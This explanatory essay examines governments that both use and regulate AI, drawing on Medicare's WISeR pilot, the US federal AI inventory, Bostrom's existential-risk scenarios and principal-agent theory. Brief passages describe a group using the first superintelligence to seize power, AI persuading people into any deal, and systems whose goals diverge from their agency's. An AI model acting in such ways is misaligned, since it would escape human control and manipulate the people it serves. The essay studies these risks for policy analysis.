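# The governance paradox: governments that regulate AI while using it to govern

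## How governments both use and regulate AI

The governance paradox is that the institutions people expect to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) also gain from using it. Tax offices, police forces and welfare agencies run AI systems, and the governments they belong to write the rules on which ones are acceptable. This dual role is undisputed, but people disagree about whether and how it weakens regulation.

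The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, both uses and regulates AI. On January 1, 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where patients in traditional Medicare now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards: a licensed clinician must review every refusal, CMS audits the decisions, and a company forfeits its payment for any refusal overturned on appeal.

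The program had early problems. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. CMS also threatened to withhold the Ohio contractor's pay. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds widespread delays and denials of care and reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of records. She wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued CMS for its files. Hanson cautions that letters released later do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The health research organization KFF, in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, expected the model to have a modest effect in its first year because few patients use the services it covers.

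CMS also regulates how others use AI. It writes the rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that compete with traditional Medicare. In April 2025, nine months before WISeR began, it issued *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) without a provision the Biden administration had proposed, headed "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence". Patil and Graham explain in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the provision would have prohibited insurers from discriminating against patients when using AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that CMS acknowledged "broad interest in regulation of AI" and promised to keep considering the matter. When CMS later invited companies to join WISeR, it pointed out that Medicare Advantage insurers already used AI to speed up their reviews. It looks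 bad that CMS declined to add rules for a practice and then cited that practice as a precedent for its own program, but it is harder to say whether this is evidence of anything.

### What agencies do, and what AI does for them

CMS is an administrative agency, a public body that applies the law under powers given by statute. Legislatures create such bodies because they cannot decide millions of claims or master every technical field. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the American form to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railroads. It describes a trap that has persisted since: an agency must become more expert to govern a new technology, but its greater expertise makes it harder for courts, legislators and the public to check.

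The work that agencies hand to AI is mostly routine. In *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, examined 200 government uses. About six in ten aimed to automate, streamline or tailor services, nearly half to improve decisions and forecasts, and about a third to strengthen accountability or spot anomalies. (The categories overlap, and the OECD warns against generalizing from its sample.) Some examples, most of them from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026):

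- Sorting claims: just over half of the AI uses that the US Social Security Administration reports support service delivery and the processing of benefits.
- Detecting fraud: Brazil's Alice system scans public purchases for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it analyzed nearly 191,000 of them and triggered 203 audits.
- Drafting: a Korean system drafts requests for proposals and has cut preparation time by 70%.
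- Answering the public: Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence with the central government portal.

Governments use AI more often than they measure its impact. Only 10 of the 36 OECD countries surveyed report doing so.

Regulating AI involves writing rules, testing systems against them, and acting when a system fails, by ordering changes, imposing a penalty or stopping its use. Some rules are binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, but many are nonbinding, such as standards and ethical guidelines. Spain has given much of this work to its Agency for the Supervision of AI, which oversees both companies and public authorities and drafts guidelines for AI in public services. The OECD found that bodies overseeing government AI elsewhere focus more on guidance than on enforcement.

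A government can promote its own use of AI and regulate it in the same document. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run, told agencies in a memorandum to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The memorandum also defines which of their uses are risky enough to need special safeguards.

### How much AI governments use

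OMB also collects a yearly public inventory of agencies' AI uses. For 2025, agencies listed 3,611 uses and labeled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, meaning the output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Government Executive reports that the number of listed federal AI uses rose 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise. The figures differ because the first starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the percentages in the second imply a starting total of about 2,130. In both counts, part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government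 AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting and had made no major change in its actual use. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 listed uses.

The total is also a poor measure of how much AI agencies use on any given day. Among projects with a reported stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet been deployed, and agencies had already retired roughly 9% of everything on the list. The total also leaves out some AI in use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. This exemption matters because, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the major agencies have given at least one leading chatbot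 to 10,000 or more employees.

Data from other countries are thinner but show the same pattern. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to tools in full service. Tessono and Guha (2026), who studied the register, note that the government said it was using AI to make the public service more efficient. In a survey of 36 OECD countries, 35 governments use AI in at least one area of their work, but only 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 audit systems afterwards. The United States and Germany did not take part in the survey.

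### The double bind

Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, called the state's position a "tragic double bind". Governments have a duty to protect citizens from harm by algorithms but are tempted to use algorithms to become more efficient, so they have "to govern algorithms, while governing by algorithms". They wrote that it was debatable whether one state can do both. They attributed the difficulty to properties of AI that harm third parties in ways that older, rule-based software did not. They examined immigration control in Canada, employment services in Poland and digital services in Finland.

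Efficiency can be a duty for governments as well as a temptation, because a claimant who waits three months for a disability payment has suffered a harm, even if no algorithm caused it. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues argue in *Governing with AI* that governments which wait for every AI risk to disappear will lose more of the public's already fragile confidence. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal (2023) see no objection in principle to an agency using AI to help decide welfare applications, provided that elected institutions have set the legal framework. They do reject AI as the ultimate source of political authority.

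The conflict is greatest where a safeguard that protects citizens requires the agency to spend time or money. For example, an agency that must pay for human review of every refusal, and also decides whether the law requires that review, has a reason to decide that it does not.

### Three mechanisms

The dual role could weaken regulation in three ways, which call for different evidence.

Self-regulation by government means public bodies write, apply or enforce the rules on their own use of AI, including any exemptions they give themselves. In the US inventory, for example, agencies decide whether their own uses are high-impact. For 2025, they decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not.

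Customer interest is a government's stake in keeping the AI products it buys available and staying on good terms with their suppliers. Federal agencies report 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, so a regulation that forced Copilot off the market would disrupt government offices. The stake extends beyond Copilot, since Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details.

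Regulatory dependence means that a regulator relies on AI systems, or on their makers' knowledge, to carry out oversight. Régis and colleagues describe officials who cannot obtain documentation or audit trails and must rely on a vendor's own assessment of a system that affects people's entitlements.

In a single program, the WISeR pilot, CMS wrote the safeguards, needs its six contractors to keep the pilot running, and requires those contractors to supply data about their own decisions.

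These problems differ from regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over its regulator, and the regulator comes to serve it instead of the public. An agency can write itself a lenient rule for software its own staff built, with no company involved. A government that is also a customer may go easy on a supplier to protect its own operations, even if the supplier never asked. A dependent regulator may want to be strict but lack the means. The outcomes can look alike from outside, and one can lead to another, but a ban on lobbying would do little about an agency that assesses its own systems.

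### What would count as evidence

Showing that a government's use of AI has weakened its regulation of AI requires evidence of two things, beyond the fact that it does both. First, the rules must be weaker, later or less enforced than they would otherwise have been. For example, a law might set lower requirements for a public agency than for a company doing the same thing, a deadline might be postponed only for public bodies, or agencies might break the rules without consequences. Second, this must have happened because the state uses AI. Ideology, industry lobbying, a shortage of skilled staff and honest doubt about what works can all produce the same weak rule. The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison of cases that differ in little except the state's own stake, or a record of officials giving that stake as their reason.

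The inventory shows how far apart the two parts of the test can be. In 2024 the federal safeguards covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. In 2025 they covered AI that was "the principal basis" for it, a standard Valerie Wirtschafter has called "extremely narrow". For her Brookings analysis, she matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies attributed more than half of these downgrades to the new wording. Eight other uses gained such a label. The rule became weaker for the 32 downgraded uses, which satisfies the first part of the test.

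The second part is much less well supported. The same administration dropped the guardrails for private insurers and has tried to override state AI laws, so a general preference for light regulation explains the change about as well as any interest in its own tools. More than 85% of high-impact uses in deployment lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. This is a failure of enforcement, but understaffing could explain it as well as self-interest.

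CMS's decision of April 2025 is no better as proof. The administration changed between the proposal and the final rule, and the agency's summary of that rule gives no reason for leaving out the AI provision. Leniency toward insurers does not fully explain the decision either, because the same rule barred them from reopening hospital admissions they had already approved, except for obvious error or fraud, and closed gaps in patients' rights of appeal. An internal memorandum in which officials planning WISeR objected to the guardrails would be stronger evidence, but the letters that CMS released in October 2026 concern the contractors' backlogs and paperwork, not how the agency wrote the rules for insurers.

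## What Bostrom wrote in 2002 about governments and dangerous technology

The worry about governments that both use and restrain a dangerous technology predates the programs at CMS and OMB. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments may need surveillance and advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. He also described how a government with these tools could itself become a catastrophe.

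Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terrible regime could meet the second part of this definition if no one could ever remove it, because humanity would survive but remain stuck. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would not qualify. Bostrom wrote that it would be horrible but "endurable", because humanity could recover.

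Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. He defined three of them using the word "posthuman", by which he meant a society in which technology has given people far greater abilities and much longer lives.

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- Crunches: human life goes on, but it never reaches a posthuman stage.
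- Shrieks: a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang, and he gave shrieks a "substantial probability". His subjective opinion was that the total chance of an existential disaster was at least 25%. Readers who do not share his hopes for a posthuman future will fear a crunch less, but they can still object to a permanent tyranny.

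### Governments as a danger

Two of the scenarios involve a world government. In one, which Bostrom calls a "crunch", a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and permanently halts technological progress. Surveillance or mind-control technology protects its government from revolt. The technology prevents people from correcting the bad policy, though it did not cause it.

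In the shriek, an intolerant world government acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. Bostrom suggested that a small group could set up such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". A private company could build the system first and then become the government, so the scenario is a warning about both states that misuse AI and states that fail to regulate its developers. Researchers have since written more about this idea. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

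Both scenarios are imaginary. The paper's historical example of governments creating an existential risk through their own use of a technology is the nuclear arms race. Bostrom considered the American and Soviet arsenals a much greater danger than the first atomic test, which some scientists had feared would ignite the atmosphere. He noted that engineers can build reactors that have no chance of destroying the planet, but that in practice it may be very hard to keep the technology out of weapons. He expected the same problem with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, which states might use for military ends despite the risk of serious accidents.

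### Governments as necessary users

Bostrom wanted governments to have powerful tools because he thought ordinary regulation would fail. Regulators usually learn from accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that ends humanity. He therefore warned that people "cannot necessarily rely on the institutions" that grew out of experience with other risks. Rules that are sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere after a single breach.

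Bostrom doubted that any ban on a dangerous technology could be fully effective in a world with many independent powers and "relatively limited surveillance". He proposed differential technological development instead, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He counted superintelligence among the protective ones, despite its own dangers, partly because it "could advise us on policy". He also included information technology and surveillance, because they could make people collectively smarter and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible".

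He also described what enforcement might require. In his scenario, a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already circulating, and a defense against them is much harder to build. A coalition of states would have to limit how anyone uses assemblers and monitor compliance. It would first pressure countries that refused to join and, if that failed, use force. Bostrom wrote that the rules need not ban assemblers outright, so the states enforcing the rules could presumably keep using assemblers.

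Bostrom wrote in 2002 that technologies which help attackers and defenders equally are neutral for security, unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage. He did not explain who decides which countries are responsible or who would check them. A coalition that makes this judgment about its own members is an extreme case of government self-regulation.

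In an appendix, Bostrom outlined a "whimper" in which minds that spend resources on play or other unproductive activities lose out to minds that do not. Preventing this may require a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government. He thus treated world government as both a possible disaster and a possible protection against one. A protective world government would also have to be hard to overthrow, because the competition would continue if rivals could topple it.

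### The paradox as an inference

Bostrom did not name a governance paradox. Nor did he discuss administrative agencies, apart from a passing reference to "the agencies that watch us" in a footnote. The paradox is an inference from passages that he kept apart, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. For some technologies, a single breach of the rules could be fatal, so enforcement has to be close to perfect.
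2. Enforcement that good requires extensive surveillance and perhaps advanced AI.
3. The same tools could make a bad government permanent.
4. A government able to remove one existential risk is therefore able to create another.

Bostrom's conclusion concerns abuse of power, while the complaint about CMS and the federal AI inventory is that agencies may go easy on a technology they want to use. A government can be dangerous without being lenient, and the regime in Bostrom's crunch restricts technology far too much. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that governments weaken AI rules for their own convenience, and it doesn't address customer interest. His hope that a superintelligence would advise on policy does raise the possibility of regulatory dependence, since officials may be unable to check advice from a system much smarter than they are.

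In his 2002 paper, Bostrom discussed some physicists' speculation that particle accelerators could trigger a planetary disaster. He thought this looked impossible under the best theories of the time, but he proposed a public watchdog that could commission outside reviews of hazardous experiments in advance. He wrote that existing reviews were ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with "a personal stake in the experiments going forth". Federal agencies are in a similar position when they decide whether their own AI uses are high-impact. A public watchdog would not fully remove the conflict of interest, though, because governments also pay for most large accelerators.

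In a footnote, Bostrom leaned toward the view that the inference only restates that tools have good and bad uses, rather than raising a real problem. He admitted that dictatorships could use surveillance, added that people can use hammers to crush skulls, and concluded that these technologies were still worth promoting on balance.

Bostrom's rule for such choices, which he called Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster. If nothing else changes, the rule favors more surveillance only when it lowers the chance of a fatal attack by more than it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. Bostrom estimated neither change. His view that crunches are unlikely doesn't settle the matter, since they may be unlikely partly because surveillance has been limited, and he proposed to expand it.

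### Agencies enter the argument

*Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, a 2019 article by the public administration scholar Justin Bullock, focuses on administrative agencies and the discretion of their officials, meaning their freedom to judge a case in its context. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique* summarizes the article. Bullock thought AI suited tasks with little complexity or uncertainty, where it could reduce favoritism and discrimination. He thought humans should keep the tasks with a lot of either complexity or uncertainty.

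When software takes over routine decisions, discretion moves from the official at the counter to the people who design and program the system. Bullock regarded AI as both useful and harmful in administration, and several of the reasons Université Laval lists apply to both. For example, a system that scales easily can repeat a fair or unfair decision a million times. AI can also increase anonymity and the psychological distance between an official and the person affected. The summary mentions worries about responsibility and control but not Bostrom or existential risk.

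Bullock later worked with Young, Himmelreich and Kim on a 2021 article about AI and "administrative evil", a term for grave harm that officials inflict while doing their ordinary jobs, often without seeing it as wrong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, list five ways in which, according to that article, AI can make such harm more likely:

- a bias toward whatever officials can quantify
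- a system whose goals differ from those of its agency
- decisions that nobody can explain
- excessive enthusiasm for AI
- the centralization of control

All of this could happen without Bostrom's fanatics or a plot to rule the world. Most of the harm would fall far short of his threshold, since a wrongful benefits decision can ruin a family but doesn't endanger humanity. Centralized control is the exception because it could move ordinary administration toward the regimes he feared.

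### Bostrom's return to the subject

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those were to begin with, without choosing a political philosophy themselves. They listed desirable properties for governance, two of which are in tension.

The first property, "conditional stabilization", requires that someone be able to prevent a catastrophe in time if a global failure to cooperate would otherwise cause one, perhaps by establishing a singleton, imposing intensive global surveillance or suppressing dangerous knowledge. The second, continuity, includes avoiding an unnecessary concentration of wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues warned that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites. Its members could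 then take more of the country's output and control citizens' behavior in finer detail. The chapter contains no rule for choosing between the two properties when they conflict. Stabilization applies only "if" a catastrophe would otherwise occur, and concentration should not be "unnecessarily" large, so the decision is left to whoever judges the emergency.

The chapter also discusses whether officials understand the technology more fully than the 2002 paper does. A decision-maker who cannot follow a technical argument must choose between experts whose advice may conflict, and is probably worse off than one who understands how the system works. Bostrom and colleagues also considered an AI that could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal. A person's consent might then count only if a qualified AI adviser had helped them or an "AI guardian" had approved the transaction. A state that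 adopted this safeguard would depend on AI to enforce its limits on AI.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues come closest to stating the paradox as a problem for existing governments. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The corridor lies between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. It is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can upset the balance.

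Bullock and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AGI would let them measure much more. It would also make monitoring cheap, since software could watch every camera feed continuously. Officials might then punish small infractions that they used to overlook. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty intersections. US regulators had the company recall it in 2022, although enforcing the law so strictly against human drivers would seem draconian. Bostrom wanted near-perfect enforcement against machines that could destroy the biosphere, but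 a government capable of that could also enforce traffic law just as strictly.

The opposite danger is that governments adopt AI too slowly. If companies, criminals and private groups gain AGI first, the state may lose its authority and its ability to govern. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warned that bad actors could then "run circles around the government". *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), citing the corridor paper, describes the same pressure on public bodies to adopt AI or lose relative capacity. Older automation can also be harmful. Bullock and colleagues describe tax software that automatically audits low-income workers who claim a tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. More capable AI could consider context and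 also examine the complicated returns of the rich, though a tax agency might not use it that way.

This account allows for more reversal than Bostrom's, because countries can drift out of the corridor and may return. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to trace such movements. It places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, shows Iran leaving after 1979 and China after 1949, and rates the Democratic Republic of the Congo low on both state and social power throughout. These placements largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's own, but that is weak confirmation if the model learned from their book or from discussions of it. The placements also do not test the effects of AI, since revolutions and wars drove the movements, so the claims about AGI remain forecasts.

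The three lines of work are similar, but Bostrom and colleagues do not cite the 2002 paper, and Bullock and colleagues cite nothing by Bostrom. The agreement among them may mean that the problem is easy to notice from several directions, but it does not show that the 2002 paper shaped the later debate.

### Watching the agencies that watch

Bostrom's answer to the danger of surveillance is one sentence in a footnote. It endorses "two-way transparency", "where we all can watch the agencies that watch us", which the writer David Brin had advocated in *The Transparent Society* (1998).

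The idea works best for conduct in public. A police officer who films a crowd can expect the crowd to film back, and has no control over their phones. The idea works less well for software that scores benefit claims on a government server. Outsiders can see how that software behaves mainly through records, and the agency decides what to log and, unless a law or a court intervenes, what to release. The agency collects information about citizens directly, but they have to ask it for information about itself.

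Disclosure laws weaken that control but do not end it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had to sue for the WISeR records, and the records still did not make clear how CMS had written its rules for private insurers. Brin's principle matters most for agencies that conduct surveillance, such as the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but the public inventory of federal AI omits them.

Even complete records could mislead people. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that AI systems that help officials make decisions can make failures less likely to become publicly visible and open to political challenge, even when the underlying risk has not fallen. Drawing on the history of imperial China, Niu calls the result "chancellorization", a gradual loss of sovereignty to the administrators who stand between rulers and events. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a weakness in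 Brin's idea, because people watching such an agency would see fewer failures and might conclude that it had become safer. They might also watch the wrong people, if Bullock is right that discretion moves from officials to the designers of their systems.

Technical methods can take some of the control away from the agency. Bullock and colleagues describe ways to share selected facts from a dataset without revealing all of it, and to verify that nobody has altered the data. They also praise Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, because anyone can inspect its published algorithm. Such methods can expose a falsified record, but they cannot recover one the agency never made. Preventing such omissions would take an outside body with the power to decide what the agency must record.

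Being able to see a government's failures also doesn't guarantee being able to correct them. Voters, courts and legislators can act on what they learn only while the government depends on their consent or obeys their rulings. The regime that Bostrom and colleagues describe, which automated security keeps in power without public support, could publish all its records and still stay in power. Two-way transparency may help keep a government from becoming such a regime, but it offers little protection afterwards.

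## Theories of why a dual role weakens regulation

Unlike Bostrom's argument, an economic theory about workers with several tasks offers an explanation for why an ordinary agency would go easy on software it wants to use. According to the theory, people with two jobs tend to neglect the one whose results are harder to measure, even if they act in good faith.

### The multitask problem

The theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent. Most earlier models gave the agent one task and were used to study how strongly pay should depend on results. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder,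 while opponents feared they would drill the basic skills that tests measure and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, the agent divides hours among the tasks, and each extra hour is more burdensome than the last, whichever task it goes to. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured results. The agent moves hours toward the task that pays more, so if the principal can measure and reward only one of two tasks, the agent spends no hours on the other.

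Holmstrom and Milgrom used this idea to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to verify. A bonus would pull the builder away from careful work, which the owner values but cannot measure. They proved that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract in their model has no bonus. A builder on a fixed wage has no reason to favor one task over another and will follow the owner's wishes, at least up to the amount of work people do willingly.

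A less extreme version of the problem gives a formula. Suppose the principal can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, but the agent does some of the second anyway. The best reward for one more unit of the first task is then:

B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task, and d is the amount of the second task that the agent gives up for each extra unit of the first. The principal should pay less than the first task is worth if d is positive, and more if d is negative, meaning that doing the first task makes the second easier. When a government both uses and regulates AI, use is the first task and regulation is the second. Much of the disagreement about the dual role is over whether d is positive or negative.

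### Savings and prevented harms

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to US agencies, with Congress as the main principal. Congress cannot pay an agency by results, but it can raise or cut the agency's budget, change its jurisdiction and call its leaders to unpleasant hearings. Biber concluded that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even when the staff want what Congress wants and no industry has captured the agency, because Congress cannot be sure what the staff want and so judges them by the results it can see.

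AI fits this description well. Officials can count the results of rolling out a system, such as hours saved or claims processed, more easily than the wrongful refusals prevented by scrutinizing it. The Korean government, for example, can report how much time its drafting tool saves, but it would have much more trouble reporting how many flawed documents a careful review had prevented.

Some harms are recorded. In the WISeR pilot, a company forfeits its payment for any refusal overturned on appeal. But it loses no payment when a patient gives up without appealing, so the multitask theory suggests that the company will take the most care with patients who are likely to appeal.

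Savings are also less visible than the theory assumes, since most governments in the OECD's survey do not report measuring the impact of their AI. Governments most readily count adoption, as in the US inventory. An agency credited for adoption could both neglect scrutiny and roll out tools that save no time or money.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to both produce timber and protect wildlife, water and recreation. Until 2000, its planning rules called for specific timber targets and ceilings but set much vaguer standards for other goals, such as maintaining "viable populations" of animals. Timber dominated, as one would expect from the theory. But members of Congress also pressed for more logging, timber sales supplied part of the agency's budget, and most of its new staff were foresters whose training centered on timber. The multitask problem can therefore be hard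 to separate from other influences like these.

An agency could solve the problem by developing better measures of the neglected goal. Biber doubted that many would, because some goals are hard to measure and agencies recruit people who believe in the main mission. An office that hires engineers to deploy AI may have few staff who want to count the AI's mistakes.

### An illustrative example

A small example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be and when a separate regulator would help. An agency has 10 units of effort. It spends r units on rolling out AI and s units on scrutinizing it, and the public gains:

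6√r + 8√s

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The split is best when the last unit adds the same value to either job, so 3/√r = 4/√s. This gives r = 3.6 and s = 6.4, for a public value of 31.6.

Now suppose the agency's overseers credit it with all of the value of rollout but only a quarter of the value of scrutiny. The agency then maximizes 6√r + 2√s and chooses r = 9 and s = 1. Public value falls to 26, a loss of 18%, while the agency's own score is 20. Choosing the split that was best for the public would lower that score to 16.4, so officials who did so would look worse to their overseers.

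| Arrangement | Rollout | Scrutiny | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 3.6 | 6.4 | 31.6 |
| One agency, credited with half the value of scrutiny | 6.9 | 3.1 | 29.8 |
| One agency, credited with a quarter of it | 9.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 |
| Separate regulator, equally skilled | 3.6 | 6.4 | 31.6 |
| Separate regulator, 72% as effective | 3.6 | 6.4 | 26.0 |

A separate regulator that receives 6.4 units and can spend them only on scrutiny restores the best outcome if it is as good at scrutiny as the agency's own staff. But outsiders may know less about the system. If their scrutiny produces less than about 72% of the value that the staff would produce with the same effort, the public is better off with the conflicted agency. At 60%, for example, public value is 23.5.

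The threshold depends on how much the overseers undervalue scrutiny. If they credit the agency with half the value of scrutiny instead of a quarter, outsiders must be at least 91% as effective to justify the separation. A government therefore needs to know how distorted an agency's incentives are and how much skill it would lose by moving the work elsewhere, and it rarely has a good measure of either.

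Lowering the reward for rollout would also work. If the overseers credit the agency with only a quarter of the value of each job, it returns to the best split, as long as it still puts in all 10 units of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended fixed wages for the same reason. An order to "accelerate" the use of AI, such as OMB's 2025 memorandum, has the opposite effect unless it also raises the reward for scrutiny.

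### The costs of splitting an agency

Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied how to divide many small tasks between two workers. In their model, the principal should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. They warned that real jobs are often hard to divide this way because, for example, the same person controls both the speed and the quality of the work. When an office decides how suspicious a claim must look before its software flags it, the office is choosing both a speed and an error rate.

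Biber made a similar point about public land, where it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same hillside. Someone would have to coordinate them, and the coordinator would face the same conflicting goals. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reaches a related result with a formal model. Competing missions harm an agency by making its priorities ambiguous, but one agency can still do better than two if the tasks need coordination. In the model, coordination matters more as the ambiguity gets worse, so splitting may be riskiest for the agencies that seem to need it most.

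Concentrating an agency on a core mission also has drawbacks. Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, argues that an agency that sets such a priority for itself will pay selective attention to problems, and that having Congress delegate responsibilities with core missions in mind also has significant drawbacks. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that both remedies can lead to neglected goals or failures of coordination. It also describes another way a dual role can do damage. Staff who must both support and restrain the same people are generally less sure how their work connects to the agency's goals. They might therefore regulate badly even if nobody rewarded them for leniency.

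These are mostly arguments from theory, and researchers have tested some of them on agencies that combined two roles long before AI.

### What regulators do not know

A regulator may also be lenient because it depends on the industry's knowledge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that firms in complex technical fields often know far more than their regulators, who find it hard not to defer to them. This kind of capture can grow out of routine contact, without corruption. Ball uses the point to support his proposal for private regulators under government supervision, but it holds even if one rejects that proposal.

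The dual role could widen the gap in knowledge between governments and the companies that build AI, though the gap would exist even if governments used no AI. An agency that learns about AI mainly from its supplier's manuals and demonstrations will learn what the supplier wants to show, and its officials may then apply those lessons when they write rules for others.

Capture can make a regulator either too lenient or too strict with AI. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby any central AI regulator as well, because AI threatens their incomes. They might ask it to require licensed professionals to check AI outputs that compete with their work.

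If an agency does neglect scrutiny, its overseers may have trouble noticing. Caputo addresses this problem in describing a "capability-accountability trap", in which expert agencies tend to become more capable but less accountable. Capability is a government's ability to process information, coordinate action and carry out solutions at the scale its problems require. Accountability covers both democratic control and legal limits on arbitrary power. Agencies become less accountable because they lose "scrutability", which includes being able to follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

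Courts coped with complexity by checking an agency's records and procedures more than the merits of its decisions. During deliberations over a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedures piled up and became hard to follow too. Caputo cites a recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and changed one number.

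The trap applies to any expert agency, including one that uses no AI. It matters for the dual role because outside oversight is the main protection against the multitask problem. As an agency gets better at using AI, it may become harder to check just as it gains a reason to neglect scrutiny. Checking procedures could even worsen the neglect, because if overseers measure scrutiny by counting completed risk assessments, an agency can do well by producing assessments that find nothing. Caputo thinks AI might also help overseers escape the trap by making large records much easier to examine, and he proposes legal reforms to that end.

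### Learning by using

Other scholars argue that using AI makes governments better at regulating it, which would make d negative. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, propose "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund or provide, govern, and open to everyone. They argue that building and running such models gives institutions practical experience that "does not arrive from hands-off regulation". Sharkey (2025), in *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI*, makes a broader claim, covering agencies that buy AI as well as those that develop it. In her view, agencies have already had to answer many of the questions regulators face, including how to tell when they know enough to act and when they are waiting too long.

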